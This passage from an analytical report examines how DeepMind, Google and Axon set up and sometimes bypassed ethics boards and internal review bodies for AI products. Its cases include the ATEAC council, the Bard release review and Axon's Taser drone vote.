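The ICO expected the measures from its audits to remain in place after the transfer. The hospital had given its undertaking to a regulator, so a reorganisation at Google did not cancel it. For patient data, the ICO did more than the panel to change conduct, though its action was directed at the hospital and came only about 20 months after the records moved. Journalists had prompted the first correction, the new contract, well before either body reported.

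The panel examined questions that the ICO, as a data protection regulator, had no reason to ask, such as whether a nurse could use an app in gloves or whether a supplier might lock hospitals into its software. Its work on the safety and usability of Streams did much more than protect DeepMind's reputation, but its advice about Google had no such effect. DeepMind Health cited the reviewers' access as evidence of its transparency in June, and by November its leaders had announced the transfer that would end the panel.

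### The AlphaFold review

DeepMind's internal Institutional Review Committee oversaw the company's human rights policy. No law required its approval, although its name resembles that of an institutional review board. Schuett and colleagues credit it with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Biologists use its predictions to understand diseases and look for drugs. Reviewers of biological AI also have to consider misuse, since a system that helps design medicines may also help someone design a weapon.

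Schuett and colleagues describe two options between publishing a model and withholding it. A company can keep the model on its own computers and let people use it through an online service, which allows the company to check who they are and cut off anyone who abuses it. Or it can release a weaker version first and see whether people misuse it. The company has to choose before it publishes the model, because it cannot recall a model that others have copied.

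DeepMind chose a very open release for AlphaFold. In July 2021 it published the code and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, opened a free database of predicted protein structures. The committee helped to shape this important release while the company could still decide how to make it. It is less clear whether the committee constrained anyone, because DeepMind's scientists had good reasons to want other biologists to use their system. The committee and the project's sponsors may have wanted the same thing from the start.

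### The councils that review models now

Google merged DeepMind with another of its AI research groups in 2023 to form Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. In its annual responsibility report, Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that "approves model releases". The forum can presumably also refuse a release. Applications built on the models go through separate expert reviews. An Artificial General Intelligence Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet directors complements these forums.

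Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a further condition for the most dangerous models. It defines levels of capability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. If tests show that a new model has reached such a level in hacking, for example, its developers must add safeguards and write a safety case, a checkable argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An "appropriate corporate governance body" must then approve the safety case before general release, according to a summary by ConductAtlas. The framework's second version, from February 2025, gave three examples of such bodies: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council.

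On paper, this is a stronger right than the health panel had. But the health panel could tell the public what it found, and outsiders know much less about how these councils use their power. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the current version's governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement. In an earlier launch, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, and Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* on 9 April that it had still not published the model's safety report. Critics said this broke commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. The delay left outsiders unable to check what internal reviewers had approved, though it does not prove that the reviewers had skipped the model.

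In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, inherited a framework that the company had revised three times in two years. California can fine a developer for violating its published framework, but the developer may still rewrite it. The health panel asked in 2018 how much a new chief executive could undo, and that question therefore also applies to the present councils.

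## Google: the 2019 outside council and the internal reviews

In March 2019, Google announced a council of eight outside advisers and published their names the same day, whereas DeepMind never disclosed the members of its 2014 ethics board. Google closed the council nine days later, before the members had met. It also had an internal review system, which lasted for years and led the company to turn down several products and sales. Executives made the final decisions, and they have since moved the reviewers and rewritten the rules.

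### The AI Principles

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract, and in June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI Principles. Seven were aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people. Pichai also listed four kinds of technology that Google would not pursue:

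- technology likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, or other technology mainly meant to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technology whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

The list did not rule out all military work. Pichai said Google would continue to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

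Critics doubted that the principles would make Google give anything up. MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* included comments from a dozen experts, among them the philosopher Evan Selinger. Academics, campaigners and senior technology employees had told him that the principles were flexible enough for Google to keep all its long-term growth plans. Google also hadn't clearly defined what would happen if someone violated them.

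### Nine days in 2019

Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Walker (2019) wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council would consider the hardest questions arising under Google's AI principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. It would meet four times that year, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions.

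The members came from varied fields:

- Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician
- Joanna Bryson, a researcher in AI ethics
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher
- Dyan Gibbens, the head of a drone company
- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank
- De Kai, a computer scientist who works on language technology

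Google (2019) described the council's purpose in one paragraph of its founding document and filled the rest with biographies. The members were to "consider complex challenges" and offer a range of perspectives. Google did not give them a right to see any project, receive a reply to their advice or delay a launch. However, Walker suggested at a conference in San Francisco that Google would let the members choose which topics to address, according to The Japan Times (2019).

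Acquisti resigned four days after the announcement. He wrote on Twitter that he was devoted to research on fairness, rights and inclusion in AI, but that the council was not "the right forum" for him to do that work.

On Monday 1 April, a group of employees published a petition for James's removal, the text of which Gizmodo reproduced. They called her anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant. They argued that the people she opposed were among those most at risk from AI, because AI systems already failed to recognise trans people and governments used AI to profile immigrants. Someone at Google had defended her appointment as a way to ensure "diversity of thought", and the petitioners said this defence weaponised the language of diversity.

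More than 1,000 employees had signed by the next day, according to Silicon Republic's *Staff protest anti-LGBTQ member of Google's AI ethics council* (2019), and the total eventually reached nearly 2,500. Gibbens's appointment caused a second dispute by reviving the argument over Project Maven.

The remaining members had to explain publicly why they were staying. Floridi stayed but wrote on Facebook that asking for James's advice was "a grave error" and that he had recommended that Google remove her. Bryson also stayed, and defended herself by saying that she knew worse about one of the other members.

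Google told Vox on 4 April 2019 that it was dissolving the council. It said the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions. Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019) published the full statement.

### Why the council failed

Many critics blamed the choice of members, and their objections went beyond James and Gibbens. The ethicist Patrick Lin pointed out that Google had appointed only one philosopher, which he compared to setting up a council on AI law with one lawyer. Joy Buolamwini, whose research had exposed errors in commercial face recognition, thought Google also needed advice from people its technology might harm, and should pay them for it.

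James (2019) replied to the protesters a week after the council closed, in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*. She wrote that people had treated her with hostility, and she blamed a wider decline in civil debate. Her defenders could also argue that a council whose members all share Google employees' politics would give the company a poor idea of how the rest of the country sees its products. But viewpoint diversity is a weaker reason to appoint someone if many of the people most affected by the technology see her as an opponent of their rights.

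Other critics blamed the council's mandate. Kelsey Piper, who wrote the Vox story, called membership an "unpaid, toothless position" and doubted that anyone could understand Google's AI work in four meetings. Candelon and colleagues observed that nobody knew which projects the council would monitor, whom it would report to or which executive would act on its advice. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group, said such a body needed the authority to reject projects.

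The way Google recruited the council made both problems worse. Ellen Pao, founder of the diversity group Project Include, said Google had made a huge mistake by not telling members whom they would be working with. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, noted that Google never explained how it chose the members or what effect it hoped they would have.

The dispute over James best explains why the council ended when it did. But the petitioners and Floridi had asked Google to remove only James, and Google could have replaced her and kept the other members. The council's weak mandate made it easy to close instead, since no product depended on its approval and Google had promised little beyond four meetings and a report.

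Bryson (2019) thought the closure had wasted an opportunity. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, she revealed that Google had planned to use the first meeting to "stress test" a proposed face recognition policy. Members would have spent a whole day on it, at least a quarter of the time Google expected from them that year. The people she had spoken to at Google seemed deeply worried about what the technology could do.

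Her account suggests that the council would have seen at least one important policy while Google could still change it. DeepMind's health panel began work only after the Royal Free hospital had sent over its patient records. But Google could still have ignored the members' advice on face recognition, and they never found out whether it would listen.

The employees who opposed the council had shown they could influence the company, but they had little protection. One of them was Meredith Whittaker, who also co-directed the AI Now Institute at New York University. Later that month, she and a colleague, Claire Stapleton, accused Google of retaliating against them for organising protests (Kowitt, 2019, *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*). Whittaker said that soon after the council closed, managers told her she would have to give up her work on AI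 ethics to stay at Google. The company denied retaliating. Both women left within months.

### How the internal review worked

Google's internal review system, which Walker had described in a December 2018 blog post, continued after the council closed. Four days after the closure, The Star's *The Google AI ethics board with actual power is still around* (2019) drew attention to the system.

Google teams could submit a product, research project or sale to the Responsible Innovation team for advice. Social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers were among the members of that team, which made the first assessment. It considered how many people a project could affect, and how severe and how likely any harm would be. It could consult senior experts from across the company about particular technologies.

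The hardest cases went to the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of more than a dozen senior executives and engineers. Unlike the similarly named outside council of 2019, it consisted entirely of insiders and could make decisions for the whole company. Google's cloud division, which sells computing services to other businesses, had two committees of its own, one to review deals with customers and one to review products.

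This internal review committee could refuse proposals and act early. But unlike university officials, who cannot overrule a review board's rejection, Google's executives could approve anything the committee rejected. The executives also wrote the principles that the reviewers applied.

### What the reviewers refused

The reviewers completed more than 100 reviews in the first six months. Most projects went ahead, some with changes. For example, researchers working on lip-reading software had to explain more clearly how it could help people with disabilities and what it could not do.

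Google held back a few products, including a general-purpose face recognition service that would have let any customer send in a photograph and find out who was in it. Amazon was already selling such a service, so Google was giving up business that a direct competitor could take. Walker said Google would first have to work through important technology and policy questions.

In 2019 Google released a service that recognises celebrities in professional films and videos. Only approved media companies could use it, and celebrities could ask Google to remove them from the list. The consultancy BSR had assessed the product's effects on human rights before launch. The reviewers narrowed a service that could have identified almost anyone to one that identified a limited number of famous people, instead of simply banning face recognition.

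A financial firm wanted Google's cloud division to help build an AI system to judge people's creditworthiness. In October 2020, the division's deals committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against it. Members feared that a system trained on past lending decisions would repeat past discrimination, including against people of colour. According to the 2021 Reuters story that made the case public, the committee had rejected three similar proposals in the previous year.

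The committee then stopped all deals involving creditworthiness until Google could resolve these concerns. A general rule like this is useful because sales staff know not to promise the service to the next bank and cannot try again with a slightly different proposal.

The executive council and the cloud division's product committee worked together on emotion recognition. The council held back new services because people in different cultures express feelings differently, and software may misread them. The product committee then blocked 13 emotions, including embarrassment and contentment, that engineers had planned to add to an existing image-analysis tool. It also put the tool's four existing categories (joy, sorrow, anger and surprise) under review, even though customers had used them since 2015.

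These cases are the best evidence that Google's reviews constrained the company. Reviewers knew about the projects in time, had the power to refuse them, and repeatedly did so. But almost all of the evidence comes from Google and its managers, and it is unclear how strongly the projects' sponsors resisted. In the lending case, the head of responsible AI in the cloud division and her counterpart in sales both wanted a general ruling, so the sales team may have been fairly willing to accept a refusal.

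### The departures of Gebru and Mitchell

Google also reviewed its scientists' research before they published it, and the best-known dispute over ethics at the company began with that process. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the Ethical AI team, which studied harms from AI. Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that two senior research managers, Samy Bengio and Jeff Dean, had encouraged her to join Google after meeting her at a 2017 workshop.

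In 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, AI systems that learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing. They warned about the energy needed to train the models, the prejudices the models absorb, and the risk that readers will mistake fluent text for understanding. Google already used such models in its search engine.

In November, managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She asked who had objected and why, and set conditions for staying. She wrote that if Google would not meet them, she would arrange a date to leave. On 2 December Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said Google had fired her.

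Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said he rejected the paper because the authors had submitted it a day before their deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks, and had left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues replied that reviewers often cleared papers at equally short notice. The complaint about missing research may have been fair, but reviewers usually ask for revisions in such cases. Google instead demanded that the authors withdraw the paper or remove their names, which is hard to explain as quality control alone.

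Two weeks later, Gebru's team wrote to Pichai asking Google to remove a vice-president, Megan Kacholia, from their chain of management and saying they had "lost trust in her as a leader", according to Fortune (2020). They called for "swift and structural changes" if their work was to continue. Pichai had already told staff that he was looking into what had happened.

That month, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" earlier in 2020. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race or politics. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to present its technology in a negative light. A company may reasonably check that a paper does not reveal trade secrets or private data. But if public relations staff can change the paper's findings,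 outsiders can no longer rely on the company's research to learn about the risks of its products.

On 18 February 2021, Google reorganised the teams under Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering who would report to Dean (Grant and Bass, 2021). The next day it fired Mitchell, who had publicly criticised its treatment of Gebru. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company. News reports said she had run automated searches of her own messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru.

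The same day, Dean apologised for how Google had handled Gebru's departure and announced changes to its procedures for research reviews and senior employees' exits. Bengio, who had managed both women, resigned in April.

It is unclear from the public record whether Google was entitled to dismiss Mitchell. Within three months, a team whose job was to identify harms had lost both its leaders, one of them in a dispute over a paper that identified such harms. Other employees could reasonably conclude that criticizing an important product might end their careers at Google. The paper was published in March 2021 and became one of the most widely cited works on the risks of language models.

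### The Bard review

Less than two years later, language models became Google's most urgent commercial problem. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google's executives worried that people would use it instead of Google search. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google had created a "green lane" to speed up reviews of whether new AI products were fair and ethical, and that it planned to reconsider how much risk it would accept.

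Google built its own chatbot, Bard, and prepared to release it in March. Employees who tested it found serious faults. Bloomberg reported that Bard gave one tester advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash, and gave another scuba diving advice that could have caused serious injury or death.

Nico Grant and Karen Weise described the review in the New York Times in April 2023. Two members of the Responsible Innovation team concluded that Bard was not ready and recommended in their written risk assessment that Google block the release. Their director, Jen Gennai, then edited the assessment and, according to people familiar with the process, took out the recommendation and made the risks seem less severe. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

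Gennai disputed this account of her changes. She told the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks and harms. Because Bard was an experiment, she said, the reviewers were not supposed to recommend whether to go ahead. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business. They decided on a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and warnings to users.

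In both accounts, two reviewers wanted to stop the release, their director changed their document, and executives made the decision. The accounts differ on whether the changes weakened the warning. Outsiders cannot resolve this without both versions of the document.

If reviewers may no longer recommend against a product once it is called an experiment, as Gennai's defence suggests, managers can avoid a refusal by calling it one. The Common Rule, by contrast, treats an experiment on people as a reason for review. Bard's early users were also trying out an unproven system, but no outside body had to agree that it was ready.

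The review may still have had some effect. Google used a waiting list, displayed warnings and described Bard as an early experiment, and it attributed this caution partly to its internal debates. A limited release is safer because the company can fix faults before many people encounter them. The Bard release is therefore evidence that the reviewers could influence how Google released an important product but could not stop it when executives thought the company was falling behind.

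### How Google split the reviewers' work

Google restructured the Responsible Innovation team in January 2024. Gennai left her post as its leader, and about 90% of the staff moved to the trust and safety department, which mainly deals with abuse of Google's services. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a WIRED report based on interviews with four people familiar with the changes, called the team Google's main internal watchdog for AI ethics. Pichai had just told employees that developing AI responsibly was among the company's top priorities for the year.

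A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details. Moving reviewers closer to the staff who handle abuse could help them learn from real failures, but it could also leave them less time to consider whether Google should build a product at all. For example, engineers can make a chatbot give fewer offensive answers without asking whether an insurer should use it to judge claims.

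Then, in April, Pichai told employees in a note, *Building for our AI future*, that responsible-AI teams from the research division would move to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He said the changes would create clearer responsibility at every level. The reason for the move was sensible, since reviewers who work beside developers hear about problems earlier, but they also become colleagues of the people whose work they may need to criticise.

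### The end of the weapons and surveillance pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of technologies it would not pursue from its AI Principles. In the new version, it instead promised human oversight, testing and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". It also committed to proceed where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks.

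James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, explained the revision in a joint blog post. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead in the field. They wrote that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. They also said that AI had grown from a specialised research subject into a general technology used by billions of people.

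A supporter of the change could add that the old list was crude. A system that helps to shoot down missiles aimed at a city is a weapon, yet many people would want a democratic government to have it. But the change removed a simple rule that reviewers could use against a powerful sponsor. A reviewer who found that a product was mainly meant to injure people could previously point to a public promise, but now has to show that the harms outweigh the benefits, which executives who want the contract can easily dispute.

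In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its technology. Several employees said publicly that they had resigned over the deal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). The deal stood, whereas the 2018 protests against Maven had led Google to give up a military contract and publish its principles.

### The transfer of August 2026

Google announced new leaders for its DeepMind division on 5 August 2026 in a post titled *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). The division was under commercial pressure. Its Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months behind schedule, and several leading researchers had left for competitors. Dean, who had overseen the responsible-AI teams in 2021, was also leaving to start a company.

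Later that month Google told employees in an internal email that it would move DeepMind's AI responsibility unit, about 90 people, into its global affairs organisation. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal saw the email and reported the move, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The unit tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically.

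Global affairs runs Google's lobbying and public policy work. Members of the safety team told managers that the move would make them less independent and less informed about what the Gemini developers were building. Some asked to stay in DeepMind, but Google refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported a fear that the team would become worse at spotting cybersecurity threats in new models. Google scheduled the move for early September.

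The transfer goes against Pichai's reasoning in 2024, when he wanted responsibility staff close to the people building the models. One argument for the new arrangement is that managers in global affairs do not have to meet DeepMind's launch dates, so they may find it easier to support an employee who wants a delay. Another is that the Responsible Innovation team belonged to global affairs when Google's reviewers turned down face recognition and lending projects.

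Those reviewers, however, assessed products and sales that they could often understand from a written proposal. Testing for weapons risks requires access to the model itself, preferably while developers can still change it. A unit elsewhere in the company may get that access late, or may depend on the developers' description of what the model can do. Lobbyists also have an interest in reassuring governments that Google's models are safe, and they now work in the same organisation as the people who find evidence to the contrary.

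The unit's influence will depend on whether it can still test every important model before release, and whether its findings reach DeepMind's launch forum without first going through public policy managers. Google could publish its rules on both points without revealing trade secrets.

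## Axon: a police technology board that was followed, then bypassed

Axon gave its outside advisory board much of what Google's 2019 council lacked, including regular meetings, an early look at new products and written promises from the company. Axon appears to have listened to the board for most of its four years. In June 2022, the chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that Axon would develop Taser-armed drones to stop school shootings. The board had just voted against a much smaller version of the idea, and most of its members resigned after the announcement.

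### What Axon sells

Axon, an Arizona company called Taser until 2017, is best known for the Taser, a weapon that fires barbed probes carrying an electric current. The current makes a person's muscles contract so that officers can subdue them. Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues (2023) report in *Axon's Project ION* that about 94% of US police agencies issue Tasers.

Axon is also the country's largest maker of body cameras and runs Axon Evidence, an online service where police forces store their footage. Many people welcomed body cameras as a way to monitor the police, but a camera that recognises faces could also check everyone an officer passes against a police list.

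### How the board worked

Axon set up its AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board in April 2018 to advise on products that use AI. The board could not veto a product, and its *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) states that the board's purpose was not to formally approve products.

The board had trouble winning trust at first. Axon had invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups, but most declined, some because members had to sign non-disclosure agreements. About 40 such groups then told the board in a letter that real-time face recognition on body cameras was "categorically unethical". They also wanted the board to give the most weight to the views of people who live in heavily policed neighbourhoods.

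Axon picked the first members, and existing members suggested later ones and ratified their appointment. By 2019 the board had technologists, lawyers and people with police backgrounds, but its members thought it still wasn't diverse enough. Later members included Jennifer Lynch of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had signed the critical letter.

The full board met twice a year, usually for two days, so a member who attended both meetings could earn $15,000 a year. Some members refused the meeting fee or gave it to charity. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a non-profit centre at New York University's law school. The centre drafted the board's agendas and reports, and its director, Barry Friedman, chaired the board.

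In its operating principles for the board, Axon promised to bring any new product with substantial ethical risks to the board for discussion before launch. It also promised to explain what data its algorithms used and how people might misuse them. In 2019 the members reported that Axon had kept these promises and had never refused a request for information.

At first, Axon's presentations took up so much of each meeting that board members had little time for discussion. In one case, they learned about a product shortly before they had to comment on it. Axon then began sending short videos in advance and planning meetings around its product schedule. Employees could also take ethical concerns directly to a board member who acted as ombudsperson.

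Members could speak freely about a product once Axon had made it public. They had to keep quiet about products that were still in development or that Axon had dropped, so if they talked the company out of a bad product early, they could not tell anyone.

### The 2019 face recognition report

The board spent more time on face recognition than on anything else in its first year. Members found difficulties even with three uses that seemed relatively uncontroversial: identifying a driver who has forgotten their licence, finding missing people whose families have registered them, and spotting people on a local "most wanted" list. Asking for the driver's consent, for example, offers little protection if the driver does not feel able to refuse a police officer. A wanted list could also grow to include many people who pose no danger, since most open warrants in the United States are for minor offences.

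The members concluded that the technology was not reliable enough for body cameras. They thought a claim such as "99% accurate" was meaningless without details of the lighting, the distance and whether the camera was moving. They preferred to assess false positives, where the software matches an innocent person to the list, separately from false negatives, where it misses someone on it. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

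Suppose a camera scans 10,000 faces, five of which belong to people on a watch list. The software finds four of the five and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other people. Its results are correct for more than 99.8% of the faces, but about ten of its 14 alerts are for people who aren't on the list, so an officer who trusts an alert will usually approach the wrong person.

The software of the time also made more errors with people of colour, women and young people. The board wanted face recognition kept off body cameras at least until it was far more accurate and worked equally well for all groups, and even then members would only reconsider the technology. They refused to endorse any system that police could customise completely, and thought no jurisdiction should adopt face recognition without an open, democratic process.

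The board asked Axon to commit not to develop face-matching products for its cameras or for Axon Evidence. In a statement quoted by Complex, Smith replied that, "consistent with the board's recommendation", Axon would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time". The Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board* describes this as agreement, but Smith promised less than the board requested. He mentioned only sales on body cameras, and he set no conditions for changing his mind.

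### Did the board cause the decision?

Axon might well have made the same decision without a board. It told board members that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product. Body-camera batteries could not power continuous scanning for a whole shift, and Smith cited "technological limitations" as well as ethical concerns. Google had also declined to sell a general face recognition service the year before.

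But police agencies wanted the feature, as Smith later acknowledged in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (2025). Axon could have started work on it and waited for the software and batteries to improve. Instead, the board persuaded the company to make a public commitment, so Axon would have to explain any later change of course.

Axon probably had nothing to sell in 2019 because the technology was too weak. The board helps explain why the company said so publicly, and perhaps why it waited six years to test the idea on the street. The board therefore had influence, but it isn't clear that it constrained Axon, because there is no sign that anyone inside the company was pushing for a launch.

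Axon's withdrawal of another product is somewhat better evidence, because the company had a tool to give up. It dropped new software for collecting data from social media websites after the board objected. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists this among the members' successes. It says they also persuaded Axon to promote legislation on licence plate readers and to set up a group of community leaders to comment on its products. The members did not say how much Axon wanted to keep the social media tool.

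### The vote on Taser drones

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned to develop ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. The board formed a subcommittee and spent more than a year on the proposal.

Several members thought some uses, such as controlling protests or patrolling borders, did not deserve further consideration. The board decided to examine only the use it found most persuasive, which was confronting an armed person. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so police in that situation often use a gun instead. A drone could let them use a Taser from a safer distance, which might save the person's life.

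The board then designed a limited trial with strict safeguards, including these:

- A human would decide on every shot, and a supervisor would have to confirm that it complied with policy before the weapon unlocked.
- The operator would be at the scene and, unless this was dangerous, able to see both the drone and the suspect.
- Local legislators would have to authorise the trial.
- Police would have to investigate each use and publish a report on it.
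- Axon could disable the weapon if a police force misused it.

Members also wanted to know whether Tasers reduce the use of force, and Axon agreed to fund a review of the research. The few studies that tried to measure cause and effect gave mixed results. In Chicago, officers used force 10% more often after they received Tasers and did not use their guns any less. A British study found a 23% increase in the use of force when officers with Tasers were on duty, although the more aggressive officers may have been the first to volunteer for Taser training.

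In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 to recommend that Axon not go ahead, even with every safeguard in place. The four dissenters pointed out that US police had shot and killed more than 1,000 people in the previous year. They thought the safeguards were strong enough for a trial in a few cities.

The eight opponents agreed that the drones might save lives but doubted that the safeguards would work in practice. Police departments often fail to enforce their own policies, and officers fired by one department can find work at another. If the trial succeeded, Axon could sell the drones to many of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies, including badly run ones. The members knew that Axon could ignore their vote, and they began writing a public report to explain the vote.

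### The announcement and the resignations

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 21 people at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the board's vote, Axon announced that it had formally begun developing a Taser drone to stop mass shootings. It aimed for a working prototype in 2023 and a complete system in 2024. A video from Smith showed drones in school ceilings that a remote pilot would launch after a teacher pressed a panic button, according to Fortune (2022).

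Smith argued that the only available response to a mass shooter was another person with a gun, and that the country got stuck in "fruitless debates" after each attack. He compared the drones to the sprinklers and hydrants that protect buildings from fire. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported that he also told the Associated Press he had gone public partly because the police response at Uvalde had badly disappointed him.

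Axon disclosed in its press release, which UAS Vision reproduced, that a majority of the board had advised against proceeding and that the company had asked the board to look again because of the shootings. Smith said he wanted a public discussion, and holding one before a product exists has some merit. But he had announced a development programme with a timetable, and the board had never assessed the use of armed drones in schools.

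Axon told the board members about the announcement shortly before making it. "I begged Rick not to go public," Friedman later said in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Friedman saw no reason to hurry, since any product was years away on Axon's schedule.

The members also thought the plan would not work. Attackers often wear body armour, which can make a Taser useless. A drone cannot open a classroom door, though Axon later suggested cutting openings in the doors. The plan depended on live camera surveillance inside schools, which the board had warned Axon against for years.

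The members accused Axon of breaking its promise to consult them. Axon had promised to discuss products before launch, and also to discuss risky products that it was only considering. A drone for schools was clearly one of those, so the promise applied even though Axon had not launched anything.

On Sunday 5 June, Smith announced that Axon was pausing the project "in light of feedback". Board member Wael Abd-Almageed had already told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were resigning, according to Al Arabiya English's *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022). The nine published their statement the next day. They had known from the start that they could only advise, and Axon had rejected their advice before. This time, they wrote, they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". Smith called it unfortunate that they had left before he could address their technical questions.

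Nine members resigned but only eight had voted against the trial, so at least one person who supported a limited trial also left. People on both sides of the vote evidently considered Axon's treatment of the board a serious matter.

The board's vote had not stopped the project. The timing suggests that the resignation of most board members was a large part of why Axon later paused it, although the company was also facing public criticism. Advisers who resign in protest cannot apply that pressure again.

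### What happened to the drones

Friedman and eight other former members published their reasons in January 2023. Their non-disclosure agreements did not prevent this, because Axon had already made the plan public.

Axon had not given up the idea of a Taser drone. In April 2023 it described robots with "less-lethal" weapons as a longer-term opportunity, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. In September it told The Markup that it was still exploring the Taser drone but had nothing for sale.

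Some of the pressure now came from shareholders. The Jubitz Family Foundation, which promotes alternatives to violence, proposed that Axon stop developing the drones. Axon responded by estimating that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings. Axon did not share the analysis behind this figure when The Markup asked about it.

### The council that replaced the board

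Axon announced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council in September 2022. Its members are academics and community leaders, which partly addresses the complaint in the 2018 letter. An Axon executive vice-president leads the council, which the company says is independent and advises on "a limited number of products per year".

Neither the old board nor the new council could veto a product, but outsiders could learn much more about the old board. In 2023 The Markup found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles, and Axon would not make members available for interviews. Axon had also removed the old board's reports from its website. People can still read them because the Policing Project kept copies, which is a good reason to have an outside organisation administer a board.

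The council may give Axon excellent advice. But if its members objected to a product and the company went ahead anyway, the public would probably not find out unless the members resigned.

### The Edmonton face recognition trial

On 2 December 2025 Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of face recognition on body cameras. It began the next day with up to 50 officers. The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) describes the force as the first in the world to test Axon's version.

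The cameras looked for about 7,000 people. The main watch list had 6,341 names, including people police had marked as violent, armed or likely to escape, according to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press story. Another 724 people had at least one serious criminal warrant. This was close to the "most wanted" use Axon's old board considered in 2019.

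Police planned to run the trial in daylight until the end of December. Officers would not learn of a match while on patrol, because staff would check the results later at the station. This protected innocent people from being stopped because of a false alert. The police hope eventually to warn officers when a potentially dangerous person is nearby.

Friedman objected that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or review by experts. He wanted the company to publish its evaluations and show that the technology had improved since 2019. He also thought elected local officials should discuss it first, because the decision did not belong to police agencies alone and "certainly not" to vendors.

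Smith replied that the trial was "early-stage field research" and not a launch. He said face recognition had become much more accurate, and Axon needed to learn how it performed in real conditions. He said testing outside the United States could also provide lessons for later trials at home. The new council had contributed "insights", he added, but he did not say what its members had recommended or whether any had objected.

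Parts of Smith's plan resemble the old board's advice. Axon would set the software to avoid false positives even if that meant missing some people on the list, a human would check every match, and the system would immediately discard faces that did not resemble anyone on the list.

The trial did not clearly meet the old board's main condition, equal performance for all groups. Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle affect every face recognition system, and can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. But the condition applied to deployment, and Axon can reasonably argue that a trial with no live alerts is not deployment. Google made a similar argument when it called Bard an experiment.

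Police must submit a privacy assessment for projects of this kind, and they sent theirs to Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, on the day of the announcement. They said they did not need her approval. McLeod replied that the law has "no exception" for pilots, Biometric Update reported. The Edmonton Police Commission had reviewed the plan in September 2025 and raised no objections because it was only a pilot.

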